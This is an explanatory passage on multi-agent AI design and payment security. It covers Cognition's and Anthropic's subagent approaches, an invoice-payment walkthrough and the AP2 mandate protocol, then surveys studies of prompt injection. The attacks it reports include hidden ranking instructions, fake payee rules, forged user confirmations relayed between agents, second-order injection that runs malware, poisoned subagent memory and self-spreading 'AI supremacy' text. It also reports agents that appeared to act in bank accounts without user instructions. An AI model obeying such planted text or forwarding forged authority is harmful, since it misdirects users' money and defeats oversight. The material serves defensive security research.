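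### The case for a single writer

That same month, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposing case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article imagines an agent that must copy the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. Two subagents misunderstand their tasks. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

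Giving both subagents the original request does not fully solve this. In a real job, the request follows a long conversation, and the main agent has already learned things from the code that affect what the request means. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what earlier agents did. Even then, two agents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices about style or unusual cases, so their work may not fit together even if each choice is reasonable alone. Yan concluded that most builders should use one agent working in a single sequence, and for very long jobs should add a model that compresses the history into its key decisions.

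Yan argues from examples and Cognition's experience, with no measured comparison. The argument also rested partly on the limits of the models of the time. Yan thought that agents discussing their work with each other would not yet be much more reliable than one agent working alone. As support, Yan cited Claude Code, whose subagents in June 2025 mostly answered questions, wrote no code and never worked in parallel with the main agent.

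Both companies have since changed their approach. Claude Code's subagents can now edit files, and by default they run in the background while the main agent continues. In May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a program that starts and coordinates many subagents, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. These are on by default for most paid plans. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the software shows the user what it is about to run and asks for confirmation the first time. Developers used such workflows to rewrite Bun, a widely used programming tool, in a different programming language. Anthropic still advises restraint with everyday work, saying that most traditional coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers.

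Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, now accepts more delegation but still objects to agents writing in parallel. In most of the arrangements that work at Cognition, one agent makes changes while others advise it. One reason for the change was that use of Devin among Cognition's largest business customers rose about eightfold in six months. People who ran many agents found that planning, managing and reviewing had become the slow part of the work, and some wrote scripts so that Devins could manage other Devins.

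Yan's most surprising finding is that Devin Review, a separate agent that checks Devin's code, works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand, which seems to contradict the advice of 2025. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. These figures come from Cognition, which sells the reviewer and gives no count of false alarms. Yan explains that a reviewer with a clean context has less to distract it and has to work out what the code does from the code itself. It can also question an insecure design that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it. The coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which findings to act on. Sharing context helps an agent that continues a piece of work, because it needs the earlier decisions, but an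 agent that checks the work may inherit the mistakes along with them.

This supports using the search agent and the independent reviewer for the shop's bug. The test runner that also repairs code is more doubtful, because it is a second agent changing the code with only a brief message to work from. It may undo a choice the main agent made without knowing the reason for it.

For larger jobs, Cognition now uses several agents that write code. Devin can divide a task such as converting 50 files among "managed Devins", each with its own isolated virtual machine so that their edits cannot collide while they work. The coordinating Devin groups the files into independent packages, follows progress and resolves conflicts. According to Cognition, it can also read the full record of what each managed Devin did, which is much more than the summary that a Claude Code subagent returns. Yan reports that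 getting this delegation to work took considerable effort, because the coordinating agents gave overly detailed instructions with little context on the code and treated the other agents as if they had the same information. Devin now divides large tasks without being told to, and by default it starts the new sessions without asking the user.

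## How does a request in an email become a payment?

A completed bank transfer is much harder to reverse than a coding agent's mistake, which a developer can usually undo before it reaches customers. In a chain that pays bills, it therefore matters what each agent has checked and what it has taken on trust. The invoice example shows the difference between checking and trusting, even when everyone involved is honest.

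### One invoice, from inbox to receipt

Suppose a heating engineer services the user's boiler and emails an invoice for $480. The user has paid this engineer before, so the engineer's bank details are on the payment agent's list of saved payees. The steps below describe a plausible design, not a particular product.

When the email arrives, the user's mail service can check that it came from a server that the sender's domain has approved. That check does not cover the contents. The email agent assumes that the engineer did the work and that $480 was the agreed price.

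The email agent then picks out the payee, the amount, the due date and the invoice number. Ordinary software can confirm that the amount is a number and any account number has the right format, but not that the model copied the total instead of the subtotal, or that the bill is new and not a copy of one the user paid last week. A business would compare the invoice with its purchase order. Few households keep such records, though the email agent could search the mailbox for the engineer's original quote.

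Next, the email agent asks the payment agent to pay the engineer $480 for that invoice. If the platform authenticates its agents, the payment agent can be sure that the request came from the user's own email agent. But its only evidence that the user wants to pay is the email agent's request.

At this point, something has to check that the payment is authorized. The payment agent's software can compare the payee with the saved list and the amount with a limit the user has set. These checks are reliable as long as ordinary code performs them and the model cannot edit the list or the limit. A small payment might go through automatically, while a larger one waits for the user's approval. That approval is most useful when the screen shows the payee and amount the bank will receive, because a model's summary of them could be wrong. Even then, the user may approve the bill because it looks familiar.

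The bank checks the login or access token and the balance, and perhaps whether the payee's name matches the account, but it never sees the invoice. Its systems treat anyone who presents valid credentials as acting for the customer.

Finally, the bank returns a transaction reference, and the payment agent reports to the email agent. The email agent files the receipt and tells the user. The reference is good evidence that $480 went to a particular account, but not that the user owed the money. If the report gets lost and the email agent sends the request again, the payment agent could pay twice unless it checks the invoice number against earlier payments.

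### Getting the request to the right agent

Splitting a payment among agents adds the more basic risk that the request never reaches an agent that can act on it. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) measures how often this happens in a system led by the card network Mastercard.

The system has four levels of agent. A conversational agent receives every outside request and either rejects it or hands it to the supervisor for cards or the supervisor for payments. The supervisor passes it to a routing agent, which decides whether to start a particular workflow. Ordinary functions then carry out the work, and an agent at the fourth level writes a summary that goes back to the conversational agent.

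When a workflow needs a card number, it pauses and asks the user, and software checks the answer, including the checksum built into every card number. The system stores the number and later functions read it from storage, so the models do not pass card details to each other in their messages. Chua and colleagues conclude that agents cannot alter or invent such information. This is a good reason for the payment agent in the invoice example to take the engineer's account number from its saved list and never from the email agent's message. The stored number could still be wrong, because a checksum catches a mistyped digit but not a valid number that belongs to a different card.

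The test had 1,000 requests, divided equally among four types: registering a card, listing saved cards, making a payment, and irrelevant requests such as asking for a joke. A run succeeded if it started the correct workflow and saved or retrieved the correct information. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in every role, the system completed all 250 payment requests and failed one request in each of the two card tasks. Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the open-weight models, completed 95.6% of the payments. Qwen3 32B registered cards almost perfectly but completed only 39.6% of payments, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 4%. With Llama, requests typically stopped at one of the first two levels, so the user's bill would have gone unpaid but no money would have been misdirected.

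Chua and colleagues also scored the hand-offs themselves. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of actual hand-offs that were correct) with recall (the share of expected hand-offs that took place):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4.1 averaged 99.9% across the three payment-related tasks, and Qwen2.5 32B averaged 98.9%. The Llama 3.1 models often sent a supervisor irrelevant requests that the conversational agent should have rejected, but very few of these requests started a workflow.

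These scores show that a capable model can route a clear request through several agents. However, the requests were very clear, like "Take me to payment checkout", and simulated functions replaced the payment network. The test did not include an untidy invoice with an old balance, or anyone trying to mislead the agents.

### How AP2 records permission

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and payment companies better evidence of what a user has allowed. It is built around the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact record. If someone changes the amount after signing, the check fails.

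AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. A shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order, and a merchant supplies it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, controls access to the user's payment details, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The fifth is the trusted surface, a screen that shows the user the terms and collects consent. It must not use a language model. The merchant, credential provider and payment processor may use one to communicate, but they must check mandates with deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

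There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers the money. Either kind can be open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, or closed, meaning it authorises one specific transaction.

| Mandate | Contents | Signer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | The user, or the agent's provider after getting the user's consent | Merchant |
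| Closed checkout | One final order, which the merchant has also signed | The user or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on matters such as payee, amount and date | The user, or the agent's provider after getting the user's consent | Wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed payment | One payee, amount and payment method | The user or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

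When the user is present, only the closed mandates are needed. The merchant signs the order, and the shopping agent sends the proposed mandates to the trusted surface. The user reads and approves them there, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its own order and asks for payment, and the processor checks that the token belongs to that order. Signed receipts then go back to the shopping agent and the wallet.

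The two closed mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's signed order. If a thief attached the payment mandate to a different order, the hashes would not match. The wallet can also check the payment without seeing the shopping list.

A user who wants to let an agent buy something on its own, such as shoes once they cost less than $100, signs open mandates in advance. These include the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its private key and presents both sets. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the order is within the user's limits. In an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates limit the agent to one named merchant, one model of trainers and a maximum of $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent uses them to buy a pair for $199.

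An open payment mandate can also allow repeated payments, with a minimum interval between them and a total budget. If the budget is B and the payments so far are a₁ to aₙ₋₁, a new payment aₙ is acceptable only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B

Checking a limit on total spending requires a record of earlier payments, because the latest mandate does not contain the running total. Anyone who receives a limit they do not recognise must treat the check as failed, and can ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

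The documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in the trainers example. But another example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed that example and read 20000 as dollars would make the limit a hundred times too high.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved particular terms, and that nobody has changed them since. How much it shows about the user depends on who holds the key. In one of AP2's two trust models, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential and vouches for the screen that uses it. In the other, the company that provides the agent collects consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. AP2 requires the company to keep this key away from the agent, but a merchant cannot tell from the signature whether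 the company did so, or whether its screen showed the user the right terms.

A signature is also weak evidence that the user wanted the purchase, because the shopping agent writes the mandate's contents from its own understanding of the request. AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as protection against purchases that a model has "hallucinated", but when the user is present, this relies on them spotting the error on the screen. When the user is absent, nobody checks the final order before the agent signs it.

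AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits in the mandate are meant to contain the damage a misled agent can do. They work well if the mandate allows $480 to one heating engineer this week, but a mandate that allows $5,000 to anyone offers very little protection, even though its signature is just as valid.

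AP2 is weaker at preventing the reuse of a mandate. An agent that has used an open mandate for one order must not use it for another unless it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first. The software around the shopping agent is largely responsible for enforcing this rule. Wallets, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

The invoice example does not fit AP2 neatly, because the protocol starts with an order that the merchant has signed, and an ordinary emailed invoice has no such signature. If the engineer's billing software could supply one, the payment agent could act as the shopping agent and ask the user to approve the $480. The email agent would still have no defined role, because version 0.2 does not cover how one shopping agent delegates mandates to another. AP2 could therefore give the wallet evidence that the user approved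 the payment, but it would not show the payment agent whether the email agent had read the invoice correctly.

### Choosing the product and the payee

Experiments on AP2 confirm that an attacker can influence a purchase without breaking a signature. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working version of the flow in which the user is present. It had four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the payment processor and the user's credentials, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system used AP2's original intent, cart and payment mandates, which version 0.2 has since replaced. The task in every trial was to buy outdoor basketball shoes.

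In the first attack, a merchant hid an instruction for the shopping agent in a product description, telling it to rank that product first. The agent ranked the product first in all ten trials, but never promoted an irrelevant product in ten trials without the attack. In six of the attacked trials, the winning product clearly conflicted with the user's stated preferences, such as brand.

In the second attack, a user tried to get another customer's data by claiming a false identity. The system disclosed the data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to retrieve it in three more. These results reflect a weakness in the test system more than in mandates, because the system relied on a model to decide who was asking. Ordinary access control outside the model could have blocked the request.

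The percentages are imprecise because each condition had only ten trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 100% for the ranking attack and from about 3% to 56% for the disclosure attack. The study also used only one model and handwritten attacks. More importantly, ranking a product first did not complete a sale, because the user still had to approve the order and might have noticed the wrong brand. In AP2's other mode, the user would be absent, and only the limits in the open mandates could prevent a manipulated ranking from leading to a purchase.

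Misdirecting the payment itself is more serious. In one scenario from *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), an agent asks an online marketplace for a payment service. The description it receives includes a fake compliance rule that tells it to send payments to the attacker's address. Louck tested eight models with three versions of the text and three settings for output randomness, running each combination 20 times for a total of 1,440 trials.

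The models differed widely. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false rule every time, and Mistral Large almost every time. GPT-4o followed it in 68% of trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though with 180 trials per model, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Several of these models are old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The differences between models matter more than the exact percentages for chains, because developers often give routine jobs to cheaper models, so the agent that chooses the payee may be easier to fool than the one the user talks to.

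Louck mainly argues that a better model cannot fix many of the problems, because they are in the software that connects agents to payment services. The study identifies 33 such flaws, 11 in the agent server CoralOS, eight in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework and 14 in AP2 version 0.2.0. In 13 of them, the largest group, the software checks who is making a request but not what that party may do. This resembles the confused deputy problem in Hardy's compiler.

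In CoralOS, three flaws combined to let an attacker redirect a payment. The server accepted service descriptions from a marketplace without checking that they were genuine. It put each agent's secret access code in a web address, which it logged by default, and it trusted the wallet address supplied by a remote server. The secret could leak, and the server could accept the wrong address, without any model making a mistake.

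Nine of the 33 flaws are race conditions, in which two requests arrive so close together that both pass a check before either is recorded. For example, a system might confirm that a payment token is unused and then approve it twice. In Louck's tests, a single process never spent the same money twice, but two processes running side by side did so in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57% when it was two milliseconds.

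*Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the study, lists AP2 flaws including races over payment tokens, merchant tools that do not authenticate callers, weak checks on the payee and tokens that leak into diagnostic logs. Three of the 14 flaws affected only the Python version of AP2's reference code. The other 11 also appeared in other versions or followed from the protocol itself. Louck established most of the flaws by analysing the code, ran one live from start to finish, and notified Google on 6 July 2026.

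Louck reports a 100% success rate for these software attacks, except in races without perfect timing. The study defines a structural attack as one that a suitably placed attacker can always carry out, whichever model the agent uses, so the rate largely follows from the definition. It does not measure how often attackers gain control of a marketplace or access to a company's logs. The results assume default settings with no list of permitted payment destinations. The saved payees in the invoice example are such a list, and so is the payee limit that an AP2 mandate can include, provided the software enforces it.

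### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, 13 days after Google announced AP2. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, OpenAI and Stripe's protocol connects an assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and takes payment through Stripe, whereas AP2 adds a record of permission to existing ways for agents to communicate. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. It began with US Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants, and OpenAI added partnerships with Walmart and PayPal later in 2025.

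Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on secure communication between merchants and agents during a purchase. Visa's schemes appear to be further along than AP2 in handling real purchases. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent chose a merchant and bought a book with a live Visa credential, without manual input from the customer. The bank Santander called it Europe's first live payment handled entirely by an agent. By 2 July, Visa was announcing agent purchases at real merchants across Europe. Callsign sells security services to banks and has an interest in making the change sound urgent, but a completed purchase is better evidence of use than a list of partners.

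AP2 has partners, and Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, in April 2026. But on 28 July, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, still classed AP2 as an early pilot and had found no verified production deployment by a third party. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that Mastercard has also released products or protocols for agent payments, and ranks identity above every other problem in the field.

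These schemes cover different parts of a purchase. AP2 gives the most detailed account of what the user allowed, Visa's protocol addresses whether the merchant can safely deal with the agent, and OpenAI and Stripe's is mainly a way to complete the sale. A merchant could reasonably want all three. But none of them can help if an agent bypasses them and logs in to the customer's bank with a password.

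### Who bears the loss

In September 2026, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). A month later, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported for Axios that large US banks were already finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Bonk (2026) also covered the story in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*.

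In most of the cases Mills describes, "unauthorized" means that the bank had not approved the agent's access, even though the customer had given the agent permission and a password. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many cases would involve customers sharing a login with an agent their bank had not vetted, which breaks the bank's terms of service. The customer's consent matters a great deal in deciding who pays for a mistake.

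People familiar with the matter also told Mills that agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the user. The evidence for independent action is thin, because the sources are anonymous and many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity. An unusual transfer could come from an agent's error, a planted instruction or a customer's request. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Mills gives no figures for the number of accounts or the money lost.

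Banks have trouble telling these cases apart partly because they designed their fraud controls around people. Panellists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* made this point about agents that use a customer's own credentials. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are limiting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent see balances but not send money. With read-only access, the email agent could check whether the user had already paid the engineer, but the payment agent would need another way to pay.

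In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, while credit cards come under separate rules. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* explains that the law typically caps what a consumer can lose through unauthorised transfers. An exception applies when the consumer gives access to another "person" who then exceeds the authority they were given. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. A companion article, Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots*, cites a white paper on such risks by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine and the Consumer Bankers Association. The association is a trade group whose members would benefit from a broad reading of the exception.

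Suppose the user gives the payment agent a bank password and tells it to pay only the heating engineer, but it mistakenly sends $480 to someone else. If the law treats the agent as a person, the exception could leave the user with the whole loss. If the law treats it only as software, the user could argue that nobody authorised the transfer, and the bank could answer that the user made it with a tool they chose. The case would be clearer if a thief unconnected to the user had stolen the password from the agent's provider and used it directly, because the user never gave the thief access.

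Many bad payments would not count as unauthorised. If the user approves $480 for the engineer and later learns that the engineer never serviced the boiler, the bank has done what its customer asked, and the user's dispute is with the engineer.

AP2 would give both sides of a payment dispute better evidence, but it would not decide who pays. According to AP2's documentation, a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of the disputed purchase. A mandate limited to the heating engineer would help a user whose money went to someone else, but a broad one could hurt the user by showing that they had agreed to almost any purchase. If the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf, the outcome might depend on what the provider's screen had displayed.

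Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a trade commentary, compares the situation to the early years of Zelle, the US service for instant transfers between bank accounts. Scammers persuaded customers to send them money, and banks, regulators and customers spent years arguing over who was responsible. Those disputes mainly involved the customer, the scammer and the bank. When an email agent from one company instructs a payment agent from another, both companies could be drawn in too.

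## How does a planted instruction pass from one agent to the next?

Suppose a stranger sends the user a copy of the heating engineer's $480 invoice with a different account number. In small print, the stranger has added an instruction for whoever processes the bill to use the new account and record the change as confirmed by the customer, though the user has confirmed nothing. Suppose also that the payment agent is poorly designed and can add a payee whenever a request includes a statement that the user has confirmed the details.

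The email agent reads the invoice because the user asked it to handle household bills. If it treats the planted line as part of that job, it asks the payment agent to send $480 to the engineer's new account and adds that the user has confirmed the change. The request doesn't mention that this confirmation was a stranger's assertion in the invoice, so the payment agent receives it as a statement from the user's own email agent.

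The payment agent can confirm that the email agent sent the request, but it can't open the mailbox to see that the supposed confirmation came from the invoice. It adds the payee, sends the money and returns a transaction reference, and the email agent files an ordinary-looking receipt. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem split between two programs. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which an agent with few privileges forwards a forged claim and one with more privileges accepts it as legitimate.

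The stranger did not need access to the connection between the two agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that in three studies of attacks that spread between agents, the compromised agent passes the text on through its normal messages. Ordinary software that enforces a fixed list of payees would stop this version of the attack. A signed mandate might not, because planted text can take effect before anyone signs, as Debi and colleagues point out.

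In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this example. Four automated attack services planted instructions in invoice fields in an open-source banking application with several agents. Each service had three runs, and none of the twelve led to a payment to the attacker. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not resistant to such attacks in general. In another test, an email assistant running on the same model sent phishing messages for the attacker in all twelve runs. The invoice result is encouraging, but each run allowed only one planted invoice, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not show that an agent is secure.

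### How a summary loses the source

An agent that restates a message can drop the detail the next agent most needs, even without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured this effect with 40 actions that are acceptable with permission but risky without it, such as approving a $9,800 vendor invoice that has no matching purchase order. A model acting as a safety monitor read a note about each action, then approved or refused the action. One version of the note attributed the permission to a planning agent and marked it as unverified. The other stated only that the action was authorised.

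Removing the label raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5 14B. Mistral 7B approved nearly everything with or without the label.

Hu then tested whether ordinary processing removes the label. Five models left the unverified status out of 10% to 13% of the summaries they wrote. Models that shortened notes for storage left it out in 36% to 90% of cases. In a complete chain, one model summarised the message, another compressed it for storage and a third, acting as a monitor, decided whether to approve the action. The three monitors tested approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or fewer when the label reached them intact.

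A better summariser preserved the caveat's wording 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In typical outputs, the caveat had moved to the end, away from the claim it qualified. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the actions when the note attributed the permission to the requester, compared with 16% when the note called it unverified. An email agent that writes "according to the invoice, the user has confirmed the new account" may therefore do little to make the payment agent cautious.

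Most of these monitors were small models choosing between two words, so the percentages may not apply to current products, although two hosted models showed the same pattern. With the label present, Qwen2.5 14B also refused all 16 harmless requests, so it was more cautious about everything rather than distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that unsupported claims also change as they pass between agents. If a claim has no source attached, a later reader has trouble telling what an agent received from what it added.

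### Recruiting a more powerful agent

In the invoice example, the email agent was going to contact the payment agent anyway. Planted text can also bring in an agent that the task didn't require. A second-order prompt injection makes the agent that reads it call a more powerful agent. The first agent may be unable to run a command or move money itself, but it has a description of an agent that can.

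Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 models in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. One agent answered questions from a collection of documents and had no access to a command line, but could send messages to an agent that did. The researchers hid a command to run malware in one of the documents, using tiny white text on a white background. With every model, at least one attempt ended with the second agent running the malware, while the user received a correct answer to the original question. Three of the models had refused to run it when a single agent both read the document and controlled the command line.

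The attack's perfect score means only that it succeeded at least once against each model, in up to 18 attempts. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it had little reason to question them. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier.

Orchestrators are another target, because they choose which agent runs next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that Triedman and colleagues used web content to redirect orchestrators running on GPT-4o, getting the attackers' code to run in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. The survey separates the path that content takes from the path that authority takes. In the invoice attack, the false account number travels from the invoice into the request, but the attack gains the power to pay only when the email agent calls the payment agent. An investigator who traces only the text could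 miss the call that made the payment possible.

### What a subagent inherits

Cai and colleagues study what happens when an agent that an attacker has already misled starts other agents. They model the agents as a tree in which each subagent has one parent. Every agent has a role, a memory, a set of tools and certain powers over other agents. In a safe system, a child's memory contains only what its parent meant to pass on, and the child can use only the tools its role requires. The main agent can stop any other agent, but a subagent can stop only its own children.

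They compared three open-source frameworks with this model: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They found four weaknesses, and only OpenClaw had all four in full.

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The child inherits too much of the parent's memory | Yes, it can receive a full copy | Limited, since the child gets instructions for its role and whatever the parent includes |
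| The child has tools its role does not need | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Parent and child do not share later changes to memory | Yes | Yes |
| A child can stop another child of the same parent | Yes | No, because they lack the long-lived subagents this requires |

To demonstrate inheritance in OpenClaw, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the rule or the file, but when it received the word, it read the file and reported its contents. A planted instruction could spread the same way. If every new agent starts with a full copy of its parent's memory, one successful injection into the main agent reaches all the agents below it.

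Two other demonstrations show what a misled subagent can do. One subagent made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. Another, which reported the price of Bitcoin, received a message telling it to stop a fellow subagent that was tracking the price, and did so. An attacker could use the same method to stop a subagent that checks payments.

Hermes and Agent Zero use subagents only for bounded tasks, and Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the two systems' advantage to having fewer features rather than to deliberate protection. Adding long-lived subagents in a later version could introduce the weakness they now lack.

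These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they don't include success rates. The researchers gave the harmful orders themselves and enabled command-line access, which goes beyond OpenClaw's default settings. They reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. This supports their conclusion that the weaknesses come mainly from how the frameworks manage agents, and that switching models would not fix them.

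### Why cleaning the parent does not clean the child

Suppose the email agent starts a subagent at 9:00 to work through the month's bills and gives it a full copy of its own memory, which already contains the false invoice. At 9:05 the user notices the fraud, deletes the email and removes every trace of it from the email agent's memory. The subagent is still working from its 9:00 copy, which includes the invoice.

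Write P(t) for the parent's memory at time t, and C for the memory the child started with. Then

C = P(9:00)

If the planted text is in the parent agent's memory when it starts a child agent at 9:00, the child's memory contains it too. Removing the text from the parent's memory at 9:05 doesn't remove it from the child's, because the two memories aren't connected after the child starts. Deleting the email from the mailbox doesn't help either, since the child already has the text.

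The same gap can keep a correction from reaching the subagent. If the user tells the email agent at 9:05 never to accept new account numbers by email, the subagent does not receive the rule. Giving a subagent less of the parent's memory makes it less likely to inherit the planted text, but if it does inherit the text, cleaning the parent's memory won't remove the subagent's copy. The user has to stop the subagent or make sure the correction reaches it. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn information, which each subagent would check before acting.

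Planted text can also survive in stored notes after every agent has finished. In OpenClaw, the model chooses whether to leave information in the chat history or save it to a database or text file, with no fixed rule, so someone cleaning up after an attack has to search all three places. Some systems give every agent the same conversation history. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a single injection then reaches every agent in the session and is still there when the session resumes.

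Shared files create a further problem when one agent relies on another's check. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, the main agent read a file containing the word "SAFE" and recorded in a second file that it had verified the first. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the first file to "COMPROMISED", but the record of the check remained. In the invoice example, a note that someone has verified the engineer's account could remain after another agent changes the account number.

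### Where relaying agents stop the text

A planted instruction can fail at several points in a chain, but most tests record only whether the final action happened. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique string of characters in each planted instruction and tracked how far the string travelled. The study covered 950 runs with five models, including control runs without an attack.

The main test of a chain had two agents running on the same model. The first read a web page that contained the attack and wrote a summary to a shared store. The second read the summary and emailed a report. The attacker wanted the second agent to send a report to the attacker's address. Wang recorded four stages:

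1. Exposed: the string appears in something an agent has read.
2. Persisted: the first agent writes it to the store.
3. Relayed: the second agent reads it there.
4. Executed: the string appears in an outgoing action.

Every model was exposed in every attacked run of this test. The table gives the share of runs without added defences that reached each later stage.

| Model | Runs | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
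|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whenever a summary carried the string into the store, the second agent read it and acted on it. Both Claude models wrote summaries without the string, so the second agent never had to resist the attack. But Wang's method checks for an exact string, so it would count the attack as stopped even if a summary kept the instruction and dropped only the string. The planted instructions were also undisguised, which probably made them easier to leave out.

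Across all four types of text attack, the success rate was 53% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for DeepSeek, 3% for GPT-5 mini and zero for the two Claude models. DeepSeek's results depended sharply on how the instruction reached it. It carried out the instruction in none of the 24 attempts where Wang had placed it in stored memory before the run, but in all eight where it arrived in the result of a tool call. Testing only one of these routes would have made DeepSeek look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

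A smaller set of runs placed the instruction in a PDF and sometimes used different models for the two agents. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary and GPT-4o mini read it, the string never entered the store. With the roles reversed, Claude Haiku carried out the instruction in two of three runs. This suggests that a model can omit planted text when summarising a document but follow the same text when it comes from another agent. But with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the two-in-three rate is 21% to 94%.

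The exact wording may matter too. When both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, visible text in the PDF reached the second agent in all three runs, but the agent never acted on it. When DeepSeek wrote the summary instead, GPT-4o mini acted on it every time. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o mini paraphrased it and made it sound less like an order. If so, restating can weaken a planted command, although in the invoice example it makes a false claim look more trustworthy.

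The user may see no sign that anything is wrong. In one typical attack on GPT-4o mini, the agent sent the requested report to the correct supervisor, then sent another to the attacker. Someone who checked only whether the supervisor had received the report would think the task had succeeded.

### Text that spreads itself

Some planted text also tells the agents that read it to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas and goals that spread this way. They had a language model rewrite candidate texts over several rounds, keeping those that spread best.

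In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One was instructed to promote a cause, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans, and could only send messages. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end. The AI supremacy cause spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes generally spread more easily. The text spread much less easily when the infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the message to the rest.

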